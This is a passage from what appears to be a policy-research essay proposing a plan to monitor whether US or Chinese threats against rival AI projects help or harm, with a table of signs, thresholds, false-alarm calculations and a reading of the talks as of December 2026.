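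Patell and Guest's near-term measures include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specs, the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave. A rival could read a published spec but could not easily check whether the armed forces used a model that followed it. They also consider measures involving personnel and the government's most secret programs, which would be even harder to observe. Their more speculative proposals, such as escrow mechanisms, depend partly on technologies that do not exist yet. For a researcher, the best signs of restraint are therefore steps that an aggressive government would refuse to take, such as giving up a capability in a way its rival can confirm.

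If a government makes a threat and an assurance in the same month, researchers can't attribute a change in the rival's behaviour to either one alone. They should record the date and content of each. They should also log statements by private companies, since Beijing might see a company's announcement as part of an official threat. Patell and Guest note that Chinese military researchers treated the success of Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power.

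### A monitoring plan

A monitoring plan needs a baseline that records each sign before a threat, so that researchers don't mistake an existing trend for a reaction. The next table gives the baseline for early December 2026, with an illustrative threshold for each reading. Whoever uses the plan should set the final thresholds before seeing any results. The thresholds apply from the date of an official threat unless the table gives another period.

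| Sign | Baseline in early December 2026 | Counts towards helping | Counts towards harming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to a red line | No government appears to have publicly threatened sabotage, so there is nothing to answer. | The target proposes a limit below the line within six months. | The target crosses the line or makes a counter-threat within six months. |
| AI talks | Senior officials met in September and the leaders in November. Neither government appears to have confirmed the separate session due in November. | Three sessions in a year, with delegates who can negotiate | Two sessions in a row more than 90 days late |
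| Verification | Public accounts of the talks do not list it. | Both governments list it. | A government that had listed it withdraws it. |
| Joint inspection work | The technical working group Washington wanted had not met by late September. | Engineers from both countries complete one trial on real equipment. | A government stops its engineers from taking part in a planned trial. |
| Incident channel | The governments have agreed to create it, without a public threshold for alerts. | They publish a threshold, and both later acknowledge an alert. | A serious incident becomes public, and one government complains that it had no warning. |
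| Data centres | Unknown until somebody counts protective measures in satellite images and permits. | Protection at AI sites grows no faster than at other large data centres, and the owner offers visits. | Protection grows at least twice as fast at AI sites. |
| Publication and travel | Unknown until somebody counts papers, model releases and trips for 2025 and 2026. | Joint papers with the rival increase. | AI papers or trips fall by a third in a year, with no similar fall in other sciences. |
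| Domestic arguments | American leaders cite competition with China, and Chinese plans set goals for leading in AI. | Senior officials argue for limits as protection from attack. | Senior officials cite the threat when refusing talks or raising AI budgets. |

Comparison groups help rule out some innocent explanations. Suppose the share of new Chinese AI data centres with duplicate cooling plants rises from 20 to 50 per cent after a threat, while the share for other new data centres rises from 20 to 40 per cent. Under difference-in-differences, only ten points of the thirty-point rise would be evidence of fear of sabotage. Even ten points could be an overestimate if AI sites need more cooling for technical reasons.

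Researchers should review the signs at fixed times, for example at the end of each quarter from March 2027, with an extra review thirty days after any official threat. If they looked only when the news was alarming, they would find alarming signs more often than calm ones. People who did not set the thresholds should judge whether each sign has crossed its threshold before they learn how the other signs turned out.

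Checking eight signs four times a year makes 32 checks. If each check has a 5 per cent chance of crossing the harm threshold by accident, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95³², or 81 per cent. Requiring two signs to cross in the same quarter reduces the chance to about 21 per cent. The two signs should have different causes, because otherwise one cancelled summit could push both over their thresholds.

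Researchers should also record false alarms, changes that no sign predicted, and disagreements over whether a sign had crossed its threshold. They can start with past cases. After the Soviet walkout of 1983, signs based on talks would have pointed to harm, yet the missile treaty followed four years later. After the Osirak raid, signs based on inspections would have missed Iraq's secret program. The first case suggests tracking signs for several years before declaring that a threat has failed, and the second suggests giving little weight to a target's continued membership of a treaty.

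If a sign keeps failing, researchers should drop it or give it less diagnostic weight in the next review. They should not change the earlier reading, since that would hide the failure.

### What researchers can read in December 2026

Signs from late 2026 cannot show whether threats against AI projects help or harm, because there was no official threat. The September headlines about strikes are a poor substitute, because Trump and Xi had already agreed in May to restart the AI dialogue that lapsed in 2024. Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) attributes AI's place at the top of the September agenda to fear of catastrophic risks.

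Three signs from the AI talks are clear enough to serve as a baseline. The two governments have sent senior people, they have met irregularly, and the dedicated round that American officials wanted before the September summit became part of the trade talks. The American delegate, a treasury secretary, had the rank to negotiate, so the sign to watch is whether the governments can keep to a schedule.

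Verification is absent from the public record. The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither verification nor the incident channel. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports Trump's warning in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation. If the United States refuses to discuss inspections next year, that would not be evidence that a threat had backfired, because Trump already opposed global rules. The leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability". If the plan mentions checks on AI, that would be a better sign than another statement about human control.

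Domestic arguments are also easy to observe. Bessent said in November that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, AsiaOne reports. Lonergan quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins" and cites a Chinese five-year plan that calls for seizing the "commanding heights" of science and technology. Officials in both countries were already using the rivalry to justify faster development, so researchers should count more remarks of this kind after a threat as a reaction to it only if they mention sabotage or become much more frequent.

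Researchers cannot yet use the incident channel as an early sign. They may be able to once the governments say what they would report, though the governments might still keep their alerts secret. Washington left chip export controls out of its proposal for the channel, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), which may protect the channel from one common dispute. If the channel survives November's tighter chip rules, that will be modest evidence that the two governments can separate safety from competition, but it will not show whether threats of sabotage help or harm.

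Researchers cannot yet interpret the signs from data centres, publications and travel, and other policies are already affecting them. The November chip rules also cover overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Those companies may move work home or conceal where they do it, even if they do not fear sabotage. Allegations of spying involving Nvidia's former chief executive could lead companies or governments to restrict contact between American and Chinese specialists. A baseline that started in December 2026 would include these reactions, so the counts should go back at least to early 2025.

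The leaders are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. The meeting was already planned, so its taking place will be poor evidence of anything. Researchers could use it to try out the plan by writing down beforehand how likely both governments are to name a date for the next AI session, mention verification or define an alert, then checking the published accounts afterwards. If a government makes a threat later, researchers can still consult satellite archives and publication records, but they cannot reconstruct an honest forecast after the event.
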